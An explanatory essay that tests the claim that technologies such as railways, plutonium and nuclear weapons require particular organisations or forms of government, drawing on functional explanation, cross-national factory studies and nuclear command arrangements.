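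The sociologist Charles Perrow looked at who gained from managerial hierarchy. He described bureaucracy as "the best unobtrusive control device that elites ever had", and argued that regional networks of smaller firms could have been as efficient as the great corporations, with less harm to society. In his account, financiers persuaded legislators and judges to write corporate law that favoured large companies. William Roy, another sociologist, found that the corporate system was efficient at creating large railways, but much less efficient at using resources or returning reliable profits.

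Perrow's argument concerns the size and ownership of companies, so, like Kropotkin's example of agreements between railways, it does not refute the need for a rule at Milton. But his emphasis on control fits many of McCallum's methods. A daily report of every late train helps to prevent collisions, and the superintendent can also use it to identify whom to punish. *The Chandlerian Panopticon*, a paper on American railways between 1850 and 1890, describes how the companies built elaborate systems for observing their growing workforces. Because the same reports served both safety and control, their existence cannot show which purpose came first.

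### Railways and governments

Chandler's evidence comes from one country, and comparisons between countries weaken the case that railways require a particular type of government. The historian Colleen Dunlavy compared early railways in the United States and Prussia, and the sociologist Frank Dobbin compared those in the United States, Britain and France. Both found that politics shaped railways as much as railways shaped politics. In France, state engineers planned the main routes. In Britain, promoters proposed routes and asked Parliament for permission, while American states and towns used public money to compete for lines. Dunlavy remarked that the American army's contribution to railway building would, in any other country, suggest "a statist pattern of industrialization".

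Governments also tried to make railways safer without running the trains themselves. After a collision on the London and North Western Railway in 1860, an army engineer, Colonel Yolland, investigated for the Board of Trade, the British ministry responsible. In January 1861 the Board sent his report to the company for the directors' "careful consideration". Yolland was outside the company's chain of command, and his report left the directors to decide what to do.

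Railway companies were organised in different ways. *Railroad Administration*, a textbook with organisation charts from around 1910, has separate diagrams for American, British and Prussian railways, and compares who controlled a track labourer in England and in America. All of these railways had ranks and lines of control, which supports the weaker version of the claim, that large railways are strongly compatible with hierarchy. The differences between the charts suggest that the technology did not determine what form the hierarchy took.

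The Pennsylvania Railroad gives the best evidence that hierarchy inside a company can affect politics outside it. *Power and Accountability on the Pennsylvania Railroad, 1846–1878* describes how the state legislature wrote the company's charter to make managers answer to the board and the corporation answer to the public. The volume and complexity of decisions soon concentrated power in the professional managers, and the board weakened. The railway's economic and political power then undid much of its accountability to the public. The elected legislature stayed in place but lost much of its control over this very large company. The study's account of the board fits Chandler's view that complex operations favour full-time managers. But the company's political influence also depended on its wealth, and a smaller railway with the same signals and rules might have had none.

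The federal government took direct power over American railways because of the Civil War. McCallum's 1866 report, *United States Military Railroads*, reproduces the order of 11 February 1862 that appointed him military director of the country's railways, with authority to "take possession of, hold and use" them. The railways had already run for three decades without such a power, and the government that gave the order still had to face the voters in 1864.

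## What would prove that a technology requires a political order?

The argument that single-track railways led to both ranks of salaried managers and the Pennsylvania Railroad's political power contains several claims, and evidence for one may not support the others.

Hayes's argument about plutonium also combines three claims: a technology, at some scale and some accepted level of risk, needs a protective measure; the measure needs an institution to carry it out; and the institution changes the government. In the plutonium case, a country ships so much of the metal that theft becomes a serious danger. The country then has to discover plots before the thieves act, which takes a secret police force, and the secret police weaken the courts and elections that should restrain them.

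Any of these steps can fail. The country may not need the measure, because it handles little plutonium or tolerates the danger. It may also remove the danger another way, as block signals removed much of the need for a dispatcher. If it does need the measure, several institutions may be able to provide it. A company, a local police force or a national agency could guard a lorry, and any of them could answer to a court. Even a powerful institution may leave the form of government unchanged, as the armies of many elected governments have done.

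A conclusion that depends on several plausible steps can also be doubtful. If each of the three steps is 80 percent likely once the one before it has happened, the chance that all three happen is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

Applied to government, the strict version of the thesis is that an authoritarian government must follow whichever measure the country picks and whichever institution carries it out. One workable combination of measure and institution that allows a free government, at the same scale and accepted risk, would refute it. The weaker version is only that the authoritarian combinations are easier or cheaper, so a single exception is weak evidence against it.

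### Functional equivalents

Arguments like Hayes's explain an institution by its useful effect, which philosophers call a functional explanation. Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, traced the then-recent literature on these explanations to essays by Carl Hempel in 1959 and Ernest Nagel in 1961. Hempel asked whether knowing what a thing does can explain why it is there.

Hempel's best-known example is an argument about the heart. An animal's body is working properly, which it can do only if its blood circulates. A beating heart makes blood circulate, so the animal has a beating heart. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises don't rule out some other way of moving blood, such as a mechanical pump. Hempel called such alternatives functional equivalents. The premises establish only that the animal has something that circulates its blood.

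The argument about plutonium has the same gap. Its premises are that a country's plutonium is safe, that it can be safe only if thieves almost never succeed, and that political surveillance would stop thieves. These premises don't show that the country has political surveillance, since armed guards might have stopped the thieves. The argument also needs the premise that *only* political surveillance would stop thieves, and that premise needs its own evidence.

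Hempel also saw a difficulty with prediction. The argument about the heart starts from a living animal, but a forecast about a country cannot assume that its plutonium will be safe, because the country may fail to protect it. Hempel thought such a forecast needed a further law stating that the system regulates itself and so tends to produce what it needs. In Hayes's argument, the public's reaction to a nuclear disaster provides this self-regulation.

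### Ten thousand shipments a year

An invented example shows how functional equivalents work in practice. A country makes 10,000 shipments of plutonium a year, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of theft. The expected number of thefts is the number of shipments multiplied by the chance for each:

10,000 × 1/100,000 = 0.1 thefts a year

That is one theft every ten years on average. Over thirty years the country should expect three, and its chance of having none is about 5 percent. The government decides to accept no more than 0.001 thefts a year, or one in a thousand years, so it has to cut the risk a hundredfold.

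Better guards could lower the chance of theft to 1 in 10 million for each shipment. The country would pay for armoured vehicles and escorts, and other drivers would have to share the road with armed convoys, but nobody would need to know those drivers' political views.

Vetting staff affects fewer people but intrudes on them more deeply. Investigators look into the debts, friends and perhaps the opinions of drivers, guards and plant workers, who can expect this and take another job instead. Vetting can prevent only thefts that need inside help. If nine thefts in ten depend on an insider, even perfect vetting leaves 0.01 thefts a year, ten times the target. Perfect vetting alone would meet the target only if at least 99 thefts in 100 depend on an insider.

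The government could instead put the reprocessing plant beside the factory that makes the fuel, so that most of the plutonium never goes on a public road. If 100 shipments a year remain, each with the original chance of theft, the expected number of thefts is 100 × 1/100,000, or 0.001 a year. Moving plants is expensive and gives the neighbours a large, dangerous site, but it restricts people's liberty very little. This figure includes only thefts on the road, so the site would also need good guards. If the remaining lorries carry bigger loads, they also become more tempting targets.

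Measures can also be combined. Cutting the shipments to 1,000 and the chance of theft to 1 in a million gives the same 0.001. Watching the population for plots would likewise have to prevent 99 of every 100 thefts. To prove the strict thesis, someone would have to show that surveillance can do that and that no combination of guards, vetting and siting can.

With a million shipments a year, the country would expect ten thefts, and meeting the same target would require cutting that number ten-thousandfold. Siting and guards could just achieve this if each cut thefts a hundredfold. With enough shipments, or a strict enough target, mild measures would fail to meet it. The thesis could then be false for a small plutonium industry and true for the one Hayes imagined, with its 15,000 large reactors.

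The target rate of plutonium theft is itself a political choice. A government that accepts one theft every ten years needs no new measures, but the stolen plutonium might end up in other countries, whose people never agreed to that target.

Ten years without a theft is fairly weak evidence that the guards are good enough. The country has a 37 percent chance of getting through a decade without one at the original risk, and a 99 percent chance at the target risk. It would take about 3,000 years without a theft to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below 0.001 thefts a year. A theft within the first ten years would be strong evidence that the country had missed its target, but it wouldn't show that a police state would have met it.

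### Does a need explain an institution?

Suppose that the mild measures fail, and that political surveillance is the only way to keep plutonium safe. A country still might not adopt it, since countries often go without things they need. If a country does have surveillance, its usefulness may not be the reason. Cummins objected to the assumption, common among philosophers since Hempel, that identifying a thing's function explains why the thing is present. He thought it explains how the larger system works. For example, saying that guards protect a plant explains how the plant stays safe, but not why somebody hired them.

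Timing is also a problem, because safety comes after surveillance and a later effect cannot cause an earlier event. The philosopher G. A. Cohen tried to solve this problem because he thought Marx's theory of history depended on functional explanations. Left Voice, a socialist website, quotes his claim that "the economic structure has the function of developing the productive forces", meaning that a society's property relations exist because they help production grow. The site compares this with the biologist's claim that animals have lungs because they need to breathe.

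Cohen's solution was to replace the effect with a fact that comes before it. Surveillance may not exist yet, but it may already be true that surveillance would keep the plutonium safe, just as a glass is fragile before anyone drops it. He proposed that this prior fact does the explaining, by way of what he called a consequence law:

(A → B) → A

Under this law, if political surveillance (A) would bring about safe plutonium (B) at one time, then political surveillance occurs at a later time.

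The arrow inside the brackets has to mean "would bring about". In elementary logic, "if A then B" is true whenever A is false, and on that reading the whole formula is equivalent to A, whatever B is.

One of Cohen's illustrations was economies of scale. If industries adopted large-scale production wherever, and only where, it would make their goods cheaper, an observer could reasonably conclude that the savings explain the change, even without knowing whether managers had worked out the costs or small firms had gone bankrupt.

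Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, thought this was not enough. *"Marxism, Functionalism and Game Theory" by Jon Elster* (2012), a philosophy blog's summary of his main article on the subject, distinguishes three forms of functionalism. The weak form says that institutions often have benefits that nobody intended, the main form says that such benefits explain many institutions, and the strong form says that they explain all of them. Elster saw no harm in the weak form, but he thought social scientists moved from it to the others without argument. *Functional Explanation*, AcaWiki's summary of his reasoning, calls this move "Merton's principle", after the American sociologist Robert Merton. Under this principle, whenever an institution has consequences that are "beneficial, unintended and unrecognized", those consequences can also explain it.

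Elster demanded a mechanism by which the benefit feeds back to keep the institution going. Biologists can usually assume one because natural selection provides it, but he argued that the social sciences have no general equivalent. His demand fits a wider doctrine, methodological individualism, which holds that explanations of social phenomena must start from the actions of individuals and their reasons for acting, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Individualism*. The entry traces the doctrine to Max Weber, a founder of sociology. Anyone who accepts both this doctrine and Hayes's thesis has to say which officials, voters or police chiefs would turn the danger of theft into a secret police force, and why.

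Elster's other objection was that a third factor might produce both the technology and the political arrangement. Suppose a government builds plutonium plants for bombs and also expands its secret police to catch foreign spies. Surveillance would protect the plutonium, and the country has surveillance, so the case fits Cohen's law. But fear of a foreign enemy led the government to do both, and it would have expanded the police even without plutonium to guard. If every country with plutonium were like this, the law would hold everywhere, but it would be wrong to explain the surveillance by the need to protect plutonium.

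Cohen replied that knowing the mechanism helps, but that people can have good grounds for a functional explanation without it. Naturalists before Darwin were right that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, although none knew how the bones had come about. Cohen thought that the third factor was a problem for all explanation by laws, and that the remedy was to look for cases that separate the possible causes. For plutonium, those would be countries that had the plants but no foreign enemy to fear.

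Schwartz (1993) defended functional explanation, as Cohen did, but sided with Elster in basing it on mechanisms. He argued that mechanisms defend it better than laws do, and that Cohen's laws cannot adequately account for it. For technology and politics, mechanisms also have a practical advantage because there are few cases to compare. The naturalists could compare thousands of species, but only a few dozen countries have ever run power reactors, and far fewer have separated plutonium on a large scale. Comparing so few countries will seldom rule out every third factor. Dated laws, budgets and minutes that record why officials acted can do more. For example, archives suggest that the Western Railroad had its new structure from its first day, which is evidence that the 1841 collision did not cause it.

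### Design, imitation and competition

Deliberate design is the simplest mechanism. Officials foresee thefts and create an agency to prevent them, much as McCallum divided the Erie Railroad because he foresaw that one superintendent could not oversee five hundred miles. A critic of functional explanation can accept this account, since the officials act on their belief about what the agency will do. But that belief can be wrong, so the existence of an institution doesn't prove the need for it. If officials designed the institution to meet a danger, the danger should appear in their records, and officials who judge it differently should build different institutions.

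Institutions also spread by imitation. American railways copied rules and ranks from the army, which had not developed them to run trains, and a country starting a nuclear programme may copy the security law of one that has had reactors for decades. Copying makes institutions look more necessary than they are, because many countries end up with the same institution when only the first worked out whether it was needed. For example, a small country with no separated plutonium is probably copying if it adopts rules written for a plutonium industry.

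Competition can select institutions even if nobody understands them. The political scientist Allan Dafoe made this idea central to a 2015 article on technological determinism, roughly the view that technology drives social change more than people's choices do. He argued that determinists and their opponents can both be right, depending mainly on the scale they study. Over a few years in one firm or town, engineers, owners and users visibly choose how a technology develops. Over many societies and long periods, economic and military competition limits which choices last. A state that rejects a useful weapon or industry risks losing wars or markets to states that adopt it, and in time most surviving states have adapted.

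Dafoe's mechanism favours whatever brings wealth or military strength, so it could explain why countries build railways or acquire nuclear weapons, but it gives little reason to expect them to protect against rare disasters. In the shipment example, a country with poor guards saves money every year and has an even chance of going seven years without a theft, so competition would favour it for years at a time. When a theft does happen, the bomb may go off in another country.

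Plutonium can therefore lead to a police state only through officials who foresee the danger, through copying, or through a disaster that changes voters' minds. Hayes's and Winner's accounts are both about what people would believe and demand, so historians can check them against what people actually believed and demanded.

### A checklist for the cases

Anyone testing the thesis on a particular technology needs to first fix its scale and the accepted risk, then look for functional equivalents, institutions that existed before the technology, and a mechanism. Defenders of the strict version also have to say how long a free country must run the technology safely before the claim counts as false. Without a time limit, they could always say that the disaster is still to come. The table shows what each version predicts when scale and accepted risk stay the same.

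| Version of the thesis | What it predicts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Strict, about the organisation that runs the technology | Every safe operator has the same kind of command, whoever owns the equipment and whatever the government | One operator that is equally safe without that kind of command |
| Weaker, about the organisation | Most operators choose hierarchy, and those that avoid it pay more or perform worse | Operators without hierarchy do as well at similar cost, and are as common where owners and workers are free to choose |
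| Strict, about the government | No free country stays within the accepted risk for the agreed period, and some authoritarian country does | One free country that stays within it, or proof that authoritarian countries cannot do so either |
| Weaker, about the government | Countries that adopt the technology lose more liberty than similar countries that do not, and lose more as they use more of it | Similar countries lose as much without it, or the losses come first and have another cause |
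| Growing pressure, as Winner described for plutonium | Security measures tighten as plants and stocks grow, and officials defend them by pointing to the danger | Plants and stocks grow for decades while the measures stay the same or loosen, or courts strike the measures down and the industry carries on safely |

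## Do the same machines produce the same organisation in different countries?

Comparing countries is the most direct way to test whether a technology requires a particular form of organisation. If a steel mill can run only under one kind of management, a mill in a one-party state and a mill in a parliamentary democracy should both have it, whatever their governments prefer. If the two mills run equally well for decades under different arrangements, the strict version of the thesis is false.

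Similar organisation across countries is weaker evidence than lasting differences, because imitation and competition also produce similarity. A shared supplier can do the same by sending engineers and manuals with its equipment. Similarity that comes from competition supports only the weaker version of the claim.

Suppose two arrangements would run a mill equally well, and each of ten countries picks one by tossing a coin. The chance that all ten pick the same one is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 512. If ten countries chose independently and all picked the same arrangement, that would therefore be strong evidence that the two are not equally good. But if nine countries copied the first, all ten would match even if the first had tossed a coin.

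The result also depends on which features the investigator compares. Any two mills will look alike if the only question is whether somebody coordinates the work, and different if the comparison is detailed enough. The investigator therefore has to choose the features, such as the number of ranks or who can dismiss workers, before looking at the results.

### The logic of industrialism

In *Industrialism and Industrial Man* (1960), the American industrial relations specialists Clark Kerr, John Dunlop, Frederick Harbison and Charles Myers made the best-known prediction that countries would grow alike. They argued that industry shapes societies by its own logic, whatever their ideology. According to *Convergence Theories*, an encyclopedia article, they expected every industrial society to have rapidly changing technology, frequent movement between occupations, more formal education and a government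 that administers a "web of rules".

Kerr and his colleagues expected some differences between countries to remain. Their last chapter listed forces that preserve them, including older national institutions, culture, the dominant industry and the date industrialisation began. Allowing for these forces makes their theory more plausible but harder to test, because it fits both similarity and difference between countries unless it also predicts which forces will be stronger.

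The British sociologist John Goldthorpe spent much of his career disputing this theory. In *The Theory of Industrialism and the Irish Case*, Goldthorpe (1992) credited it with boldness and clarity, but objected that it treats countries as if they developed separately. Francis Galton had raised the same problem in the nineteenth century about a study of marriage customs, pointing out that societies may share a custom because one borrowed it from another. Ireland's development depended partly on other countries, because for decades Irish people could get the benefits of industry by moving to Britain or the United States. Emigration therefore substituted for industrial jobs at home, and it delayed the fall in birth rates that the theory predicted.

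Goldthorpe also thought the theory did not explain why the logic of industrialism should prevail over other interests, an objection that resembles Elster's demand for a mechanism. According to the theory, industry needs talented people from every class, so class origins should matter less as a country industrialises. When Ireland industrialised rapidly in the 1960s, its government expanded schooling to meet this need. Many more children stayed in school, but the link between the class men were born into and the class they reached barely changed. Goldthorpe suggested that families with money and connections used them to protect their children's position, whatever industry needed.

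The Irish planners had taken their ideas, which were close to Kerr's theory, partly from international bodies such as the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the World Bank. If officials in many countries expand their schools because the same advisers tell them industry requires it, the school systems will grow alike even if the advice is wrong. In 1983, Alex Inkeles and Larry Sirowy compared education in 73 countries and found marked convergence in 14 of the 30 patterns of change they examined. They attributed the convergence to the pressures of a technologically advanced economy, but also to networks of exchange that worked largely through bodies such as UNESCO and the OECD.

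### From South Essex to six countries

Joan Woodward, a British sociologist, tested the link between technology and organisation more directly, by studying firms. She worked at the South East Essex Technical College in a research unit funded ultimately by the Marshall Plan, according to the *Introduction* (2010) to a volume of essays in her honour. Her survey covered 100 manufacturing companies in the area, according to *Joan Woodward*, a short biography from the management publisher Pocketbook. She published her first results in a 1958 pamphlet, *Management and Technology*.

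Woodward sorted the firms by how they made things. Some produced single items or small batches, others used large batches or mass production, and the most technically complex ran continuous processes, as an oil refinery does. *Woodward, Joan*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that these differences accounted for many of the differences in structure between the firms. According to a table in MDWiki's *Joan Woodward*, management levels increased with each step from single items to continuous processes. The number of workers under each supervisor was low in single-item production, high in mass production and low again in process plants.

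The pattern makes sense if one supervisor can watch more people doing the same repetitive job than doing varied work. According to MDWiki, Woodward held that the *successful* firms of each type had a particular structure. If less successful firms operated with other structures, then those structures were possible but put firms at a disadvantage. Her result therefore supports the weaker version of the thesis.

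A survey of one part of Essex cannot separate the effect of technology from the effect of British habits. But Collins and Hull (1986), in *Technology and Span of Control*, a study of 95 manufacturing firms in New Jersey, described Woodward's curve for supervisors as "widely replicated". They tried to explain the curve by how much the tasks vary, and their reading of earlier research also pointed to size, complexity and automation. The repeated finding is good evidence that technology affects supervision in more than one country, but it is little evidence about opposed political systems, because Essex and New Jersey both had private firms in elected democracies.

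David Hickson, a British organisation theorist, and his colleagues argued that the *relation* between an organisation's circumstances, such as its size, and its structure would be the same in every society. The structures themselves could still differ greatly between countries. Suppose that British factories with 500 workers have four ranks and those with 1,000 have five, while Japanese factories of the same sizes have six and seven. Doubling the workforce adds one rank in both countries, so Hickson's claim holds, even though the Japanese factories have two more ranks than British ones of the same size.

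In a later comparison, *Organization structure and structural change in European manufacturing organisations*, Pugh and Clark studied large manufacturers in six European countries. Their preliminary results suggested that formal structures of authority depended on a firm's circumstances rather than its national culture. Culture had more effect on how firms coordinated work, for example through regular meetings of top managers or task forces.

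### Similar products, different factories

Researchers can get closer to a fair test by comparing similar factories. In *British Factory-Japanese Factory* (1973), the British sociologist Ronald Dore compared two Hitachi factories in Japan with two English Electric factories in Britain that made similar products (Matanle, 2005). Dore called the British system "market-oriented" and the Japanese one "organisation-oriented". Roughly, British workers sold a skill that other employers also wanted, and their pay followed the going rate for the job. Japanese workers expected to stay with one company, their pay rose with length of service, and their union represented that company's employees.

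Dore studied only four factories belonging to two companies, so some of the contrast may come from the companies rather than their countries. But he also showed how each system fitted its country's schools, families and politics, which makes company policy alone a less likely explanation. The factories made similar products but had very different rules about pay, careers and unions.

Dore argued strongly against convergence in Japan's case, though he didn't think national systems were fixed. He wondered whether Britain was the odd one out, and later wrote of "reverse convergence", in which older industrial countries moved towards Japan. In 1990 James Lincoln and Arne Kalleberg concluded that American work organisation was being pushed towards the Japanese model. This would make the countries more alike, but a theory in which technology leads every country to the American model would have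 predicted that Japan would move towards America.

An oil refinery is a still better test, because its equipment leaves workers little control over the sequence of operations. In both France and Britain, crude oil has to be heated before its parts can be separated, and the work consists largely of monitoring a continuous flow. Sociologists disagreed about whether such automation would reconcile workers to the capitalist firm or turn them against it. *In Search of the New Working Class* (Gallie, 1978) compares refineries in the two countries, covering pay, the organisation of work, the unions and the legitimacy of managers' power. *Convergence Theories* reports that Gallie found consistent differences between French and British workers' attitudes to systems of authority. Neither side of the dispute could easily explain this, since each expected the technology to have one characteristic effect.

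Attitudes are only part of an organisation, and other studies found more similarity between workers in different countries. In a 1979 review, William Form reported only "small and unsystematic differences" in workers' commitment between countries at different levels of industrial development. Some studies also found that workers adapted to industrial life in similar ways. These findings are compatible with Gallie's, because workers can adjust to the same shifts and routines while disagreeing about whether their managers deserve obedience.

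Marc Maurice, Arndt Sorge and Malcolm Warner compared matched factories in France, West Germany and Britain and found that they were staffed differently. The French factories had the largest technical staffs, and a French worker had a very good chance of promotion to technician. French technicians typically started from a vocational certificate, while those in Britain, and especially in Germany, started from an apprenticeship. Every factory needed someone to solve technical problems, but the national training system affected whether that person was a technician or a skilled worker, and who could rise to the job. The schools and apprenticeships were national institutions that served many industries, so the machines in these factories are a poor explanation for them.

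These matched studies don't meet every condition of a strict test, because similar products don't guarantee equal costs or safety. They also don't rule out that the countries would grow more alike over a longer period, though that prediction needs a time limit too.

### Taylor in Moscow, councils in Belgrade

The countries in these studies all had capitalist economies. Soviet Russia offers a sharper contrast, because its rulers had abolished private ownership of large industry and yet chose to learn from American managers. Frederick Winslow Taylor, an American engineer, had developed a system of timing workers' movements, prescribing the best method for each task and tying pay to output. In *The Immediate Tasks of the Soviet Government*, written in April 1918, Lenin called Taylor's system a mixture of "the refined brutality of bourgeois exploitation" and great scientific achievements. He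 wanted Russia to teach, test and adapt the system, and to try piece-work.

Lenin had recommended copying American methods, so any resemblance between Soviet and American factories would be weak evidence that the machinery required the same organisation. He also attributed the need to copy to conditions in Russia, writing that the Russian was "a bad worker compared with people in advanced countries" because of tsarist rule and the remains of serfdom.

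Lenin was defending a recent decree that gave individual railway executives "dictatorial" powers, against socialists who saw it as a betrayal of collective management. He claimed that machine industry needs a single will, but added that workers' subordination would resemble following an orchestra conductor if they were perfectly disciplined and class-conscious, and might take the form of dictatorship if they were not. So by his account, the machines required unity, but the harshness of the authority depended on the workers. He justified the decree partly by pointing to bribery and sabotage on the railways when the country was facing famine. He also wanted workers to keep debating their conditions at mass meetings, as long as they obeyed without question during working hours.

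Soviet industry later settled on one-man management, in which a single appointed director ran each plant and answered to higher authorities. Communist Yugoslavia, after breaking with Moscow in 1948, gave elected workers' councils formal authority over their firms. Yugoslav factories still had ranks, but workers or their representatives could exercise some control over policy. The two countries shared an official ideology and used much the same kinds of industrial machinery, but they differed over whom a director served.

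The formal powers of Yugoslavia's elected councils don't show how much influence their members had, and Yugoslav sociologists discussed the gap between their society's rules and its practice. The Yugoslav example is therefore better evidence that large industry can operate under elected councils than that ordinary workers ran it. Even so, workers could elect councils while a single party held national power.

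### Industry and the form of government

Convergence theorists expected industrial technology to make the Soviet and American systems more alike. Many also expected it to make countries freer, the reverse of what Hayes predicted for nuclear power. In 1968 the Soviet physicist Andrei Sakharov called for the two systems to draw closer, in an essay that readers passed around illegally. The theory's critics replied, according to Time's Cold War essay *Convergence*, that industry was compatible with "liberty or tyranny".

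The critics were right about the strict version. The Soviet Union built and ran railways, steel mills and power stations for about seventy years without free elections. The weaker version says that dictatorships manage advanced industry less well, and Goldthorpe acknowledged that the collapse of the communist governments of eastern Europe had made it more credible. But he also described an opposing liberal argument by economists such as Mancur Olson. They argued that in democracies, unions, cartels and professional associations protect their members by interfering with markets, and that economic growth slows as these groups multiply. If Olson is right, industrial technology doesn't clearly favour democracy, even on grounds of efficiency.

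Ireland is a problem for the view that industry produces democracy, because democracy came first there. When the new state took over a modern administration from Britain in 1922, it already had democratic institutions. Rapid industrialisation came only in the 1960s, after Irish voters had been choosing their governments for about forty years.

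## Do nuclear weapons and other dangerous systems need command from the top?

The atom bomb is Winner's surest example of a technology that needs a rigid chain of command. Factories have run under private owners, appointed directors and elected councils, but nobody suggests that a missile crew should vote on a launch. Researchers can compare how the nine nuclear-armed states command their weapons, but only roughly, because governments keep their procedures secret and researchers have to rely on declassified papers and former officials.

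### Always and never

A state that relies on nuclear weapons to deter attack wants them always to work when its leaders order their use, and never otherwise. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, called this the always/never problem. Measures that serve one aim tend to harm the other. For example, a lock that opens only with a code from the capital stops a rogue officer from using the weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer from using it if an enemy has destroyed the capital.

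Feaver called a command system assertive if the centre keeps tight control, and delegative if people lower down can use the weapons without it. Narang (2019), in *A New Framework for Thinking about Regional NC3?*, explains that if communications fail, nobody can launch under an assertive system, but crews still can under a delegative one. Lewis and Tertrais (2019), in *The Finger on the Button*, distinguish the authority to order a launch from the ability to carry it out. In most nuclear states, that authority belongs to someone far above the officers who can physically launch the weapons.

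So that people can launch nuclear weapons only when authorized, almost all nuclear states say they require two people to act together at various points in the chain of command. In an invented example, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of wrongly deciding to launch in a crisis, and a 1 in 100 chance of being dead, out of reach or unwilling when a launch is needed. If these failures are independent, requiring two people instead of one cuts the chance of a wrongful launch to 1 in a million, but raises the chance that a needed launch fails to about 1 in 50.

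| Who must agree | Chance of a wrongful launch | Chance that a needed launch fails |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Two people, both required | 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 in 50 |
| Any two of three people | about 3 in 1,000,000 | about 3 in 10,000 |

Requiring a second person to agree makes a wrongful launch far less likely but doubles the chance of failing to launch when needed, as Feaver's problem predicts. If any two of three people can decide, both risks are much smaller than with a single commander. The need for weapons that always work when they should and never when they shouldn't therefore doesn't by itself require one person at the top. The example overstates the advantage of groups, though, because a leader's colleagues may owe him their jobs, the same false radar warning may convince all of them, and three people take longer to consult than one.

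Russia may use something like the last rule. In *NC3 DECISION MAKING*, Wellerstein (2019) writes that the president, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff each carry a communications case, and that a launch is believed to need at least two of the three. Outsiders don't know whether the president must be one of them.

### Locks, letters and committees

In the United States, only the president may order the use of nuclear weapons. Once he gives the order, nobody in the Defense Department, Congress or the courts can lawfully stop it, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Whose Finger Is on the Button?* (2017). The arrangement dates from August 1945, when President Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his explicit authority, and a 1948 policy document formalized it. But Wellerstein points out that no American law specifies who may order a nuclear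 attack. Truman's administration expected the military to be more willing than civilians to use the bomb, and saw a civilian decision-maker as a safeguard. Wellerstein thinks that this was probably right at least through the 1960s, but that two civilians could have served the same purpose.

Americans also developed electronic locks, called permissive action links, which keep a weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The military put them on its battlefield weapons in Europe in the 1960s. The locks only delay a determined person trying to bypass them, and the United States didn't rely on them everywhere. During the Cold War, the crew of an American missile submarine could fire its weapons even after losing contact with the capital. The United States is the country best known for having a single commander, but in practice its control of nuclear weapons has been among the least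 centralised. Narang judges that no other nuclear power has delegated the ability to use its weapons as far as the United States has.

Britain has no such locks on its submarines, which now carry all its nuclear weapons. In 2007 the Ministry of Defence said the locks were not relevant because so many of the crew must act together to launch. Only the prime minister can authorise a launch, but the crew have everything they need to carry one out. Since 1972 each prime minister has written four "letters of last resort", one for each submarine commander. According to Lewis and Tertrais, the options offered to prime ministers in the past were to retaliate, to hold fire, to put the submarine under allied command, or to let the commander choose. A commander told to choose would have more discretion than even Engels gave the captain of his ship, because he could decide for a country whose government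 might no longer exist. During the Cold War the Royal Air Force also had standing authority to retaliate after a nuclear attack if it could not reach any political leader.

Pakistan gives authority over its nuclear weapons to a committee, the National Command Authority. In 2019, Lewis and Tertrais described it as having five political and four military members, with the prime minister as chair. It sought consensus but could decide by majority vote. By most accounts, Pakistan keeps its weapons under tight central control in peacetime and stores the warheads apart from the missiles. Narang expects this to change early in a war with India, which has stronger conventional forces. Pakistan wants its short-range missiles to deter an Indian invasion, so they have to work even if India cuts their communications. Their crews would therefore probably gain the ability to fire them. Arceneaux (2023),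 in *Nuclear Command and Control and Strategic Stability*, argues that such early delegation makes nuclear use more likely even if neither side crosses the other's declared limits. Pakistan seems to accept a higher risk of unwanted use to lower the risk that its weapons fail.

The committee's leadership has also changed with Pakistan's domestic politics. General Pervez Musharraf, who had taken power in a coup, set up the Authority in 2000, and the president chaired it. An elected government made the prime minister chair in 2009, and a 2010 law confirmed this as part of a wider effort to reduce the president's powers. In November 2025 a constitutional amendment created a Chief of Defence Forces, a post that the army chief holds, and a National Strategic Command to run the nuclear forces of all three services. The Quint's *General Aamer Raza’s Appointment Signals a New Military Order in Pakistan*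 (2026) reports that the prime minister still chairs the Authority, but appoints the head of the new command on the recommendation of the Chief of Defence Forces. The National Assembly amended the 2010 law on 20 August 2026. The cabinet had approved the bill only that morning, according to the Bangladeshi newspaper Manab Zamin's *পাকিস্তানের সামরিক কমান্ডে বড় রদবদল, নেপথ্যে কী?* (2026).

Other states have different arrangements. France appears to split the launch codes between the president and a senior officer on his staff, and Israel seems to require two ministers to agree. China is believed to require the heads of two committees to agree, but one man has held both posts, which removes the check.

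Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, explains the nuclear command systems of India, Pakistan and Britain with three conditions: a stronger enemy nearby, domestic threats to the regime, and the independence of the armed forces. All three are features of the country that owns the weapons. If he is right, the physics of nuclear weapons sets some limits on how they can be commanded, but within those limits command depends mostly on strategy and domestic politics.

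### From the weapon to the state

American secrecy law applied to civilians from the start, so it is a good test of Winner's warning that the habits of nuclear command could spread into public life.

The secrecy began with the Manhattan Project, which built the first bombs during the Second World War. Relyea, in *INFORMATION, SECRECY, AND ATOMIC ENERGY*, reports that the project's security staff had investigated some 400,000 employees by August 1945, and that a censorship programme covered 370 newspapers and 70 magazines. Truman, then a senator leading a committee that examined defence spending, called off inquiries into some of the project's plants at the War Secretary's request. He learned what they were making only after he became president.

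The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 extended the secrecy into peacetime. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing the material for them, and using that material to generate power. Other military information becomes secret only when an official classifies it, but Restricted Data was "born secret" and stayed secret until the government released it. The maximum punishment for disclosure was death, and people with access had to pass an investigation of their "character, association, and loyalty". In 1954 Congress let private companies develop reactors, and their employees had to pass the same investigations to see the data. In 1956 a legal commentator noted that clearances had reached a growing part of the private economy with no direct connection to defence.

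*The Progressive*, a left-leaning monthly in Wisconsin, asked a freelance writer, Howard Morland, for an article on nuclear secrecy. Morland, who had taken only a few undergraduate science courses, spent six months reading, visiting weapons plants and museums, and interviewing officials, and then described how he thought a hydrogen bomb worked. *Born Secret* (DeVolpi, Marsh and colleagues, 1981) recounts that the Department of Energy objected and that a federal court forbade publication on 9 March 1979. The ban lasted about half a year, the longest such restraint in American history up to then. The government dropped the case that September, after a newspaper had printed similar information, so no higher court ruled on whether the born-secret rule was constitutional.

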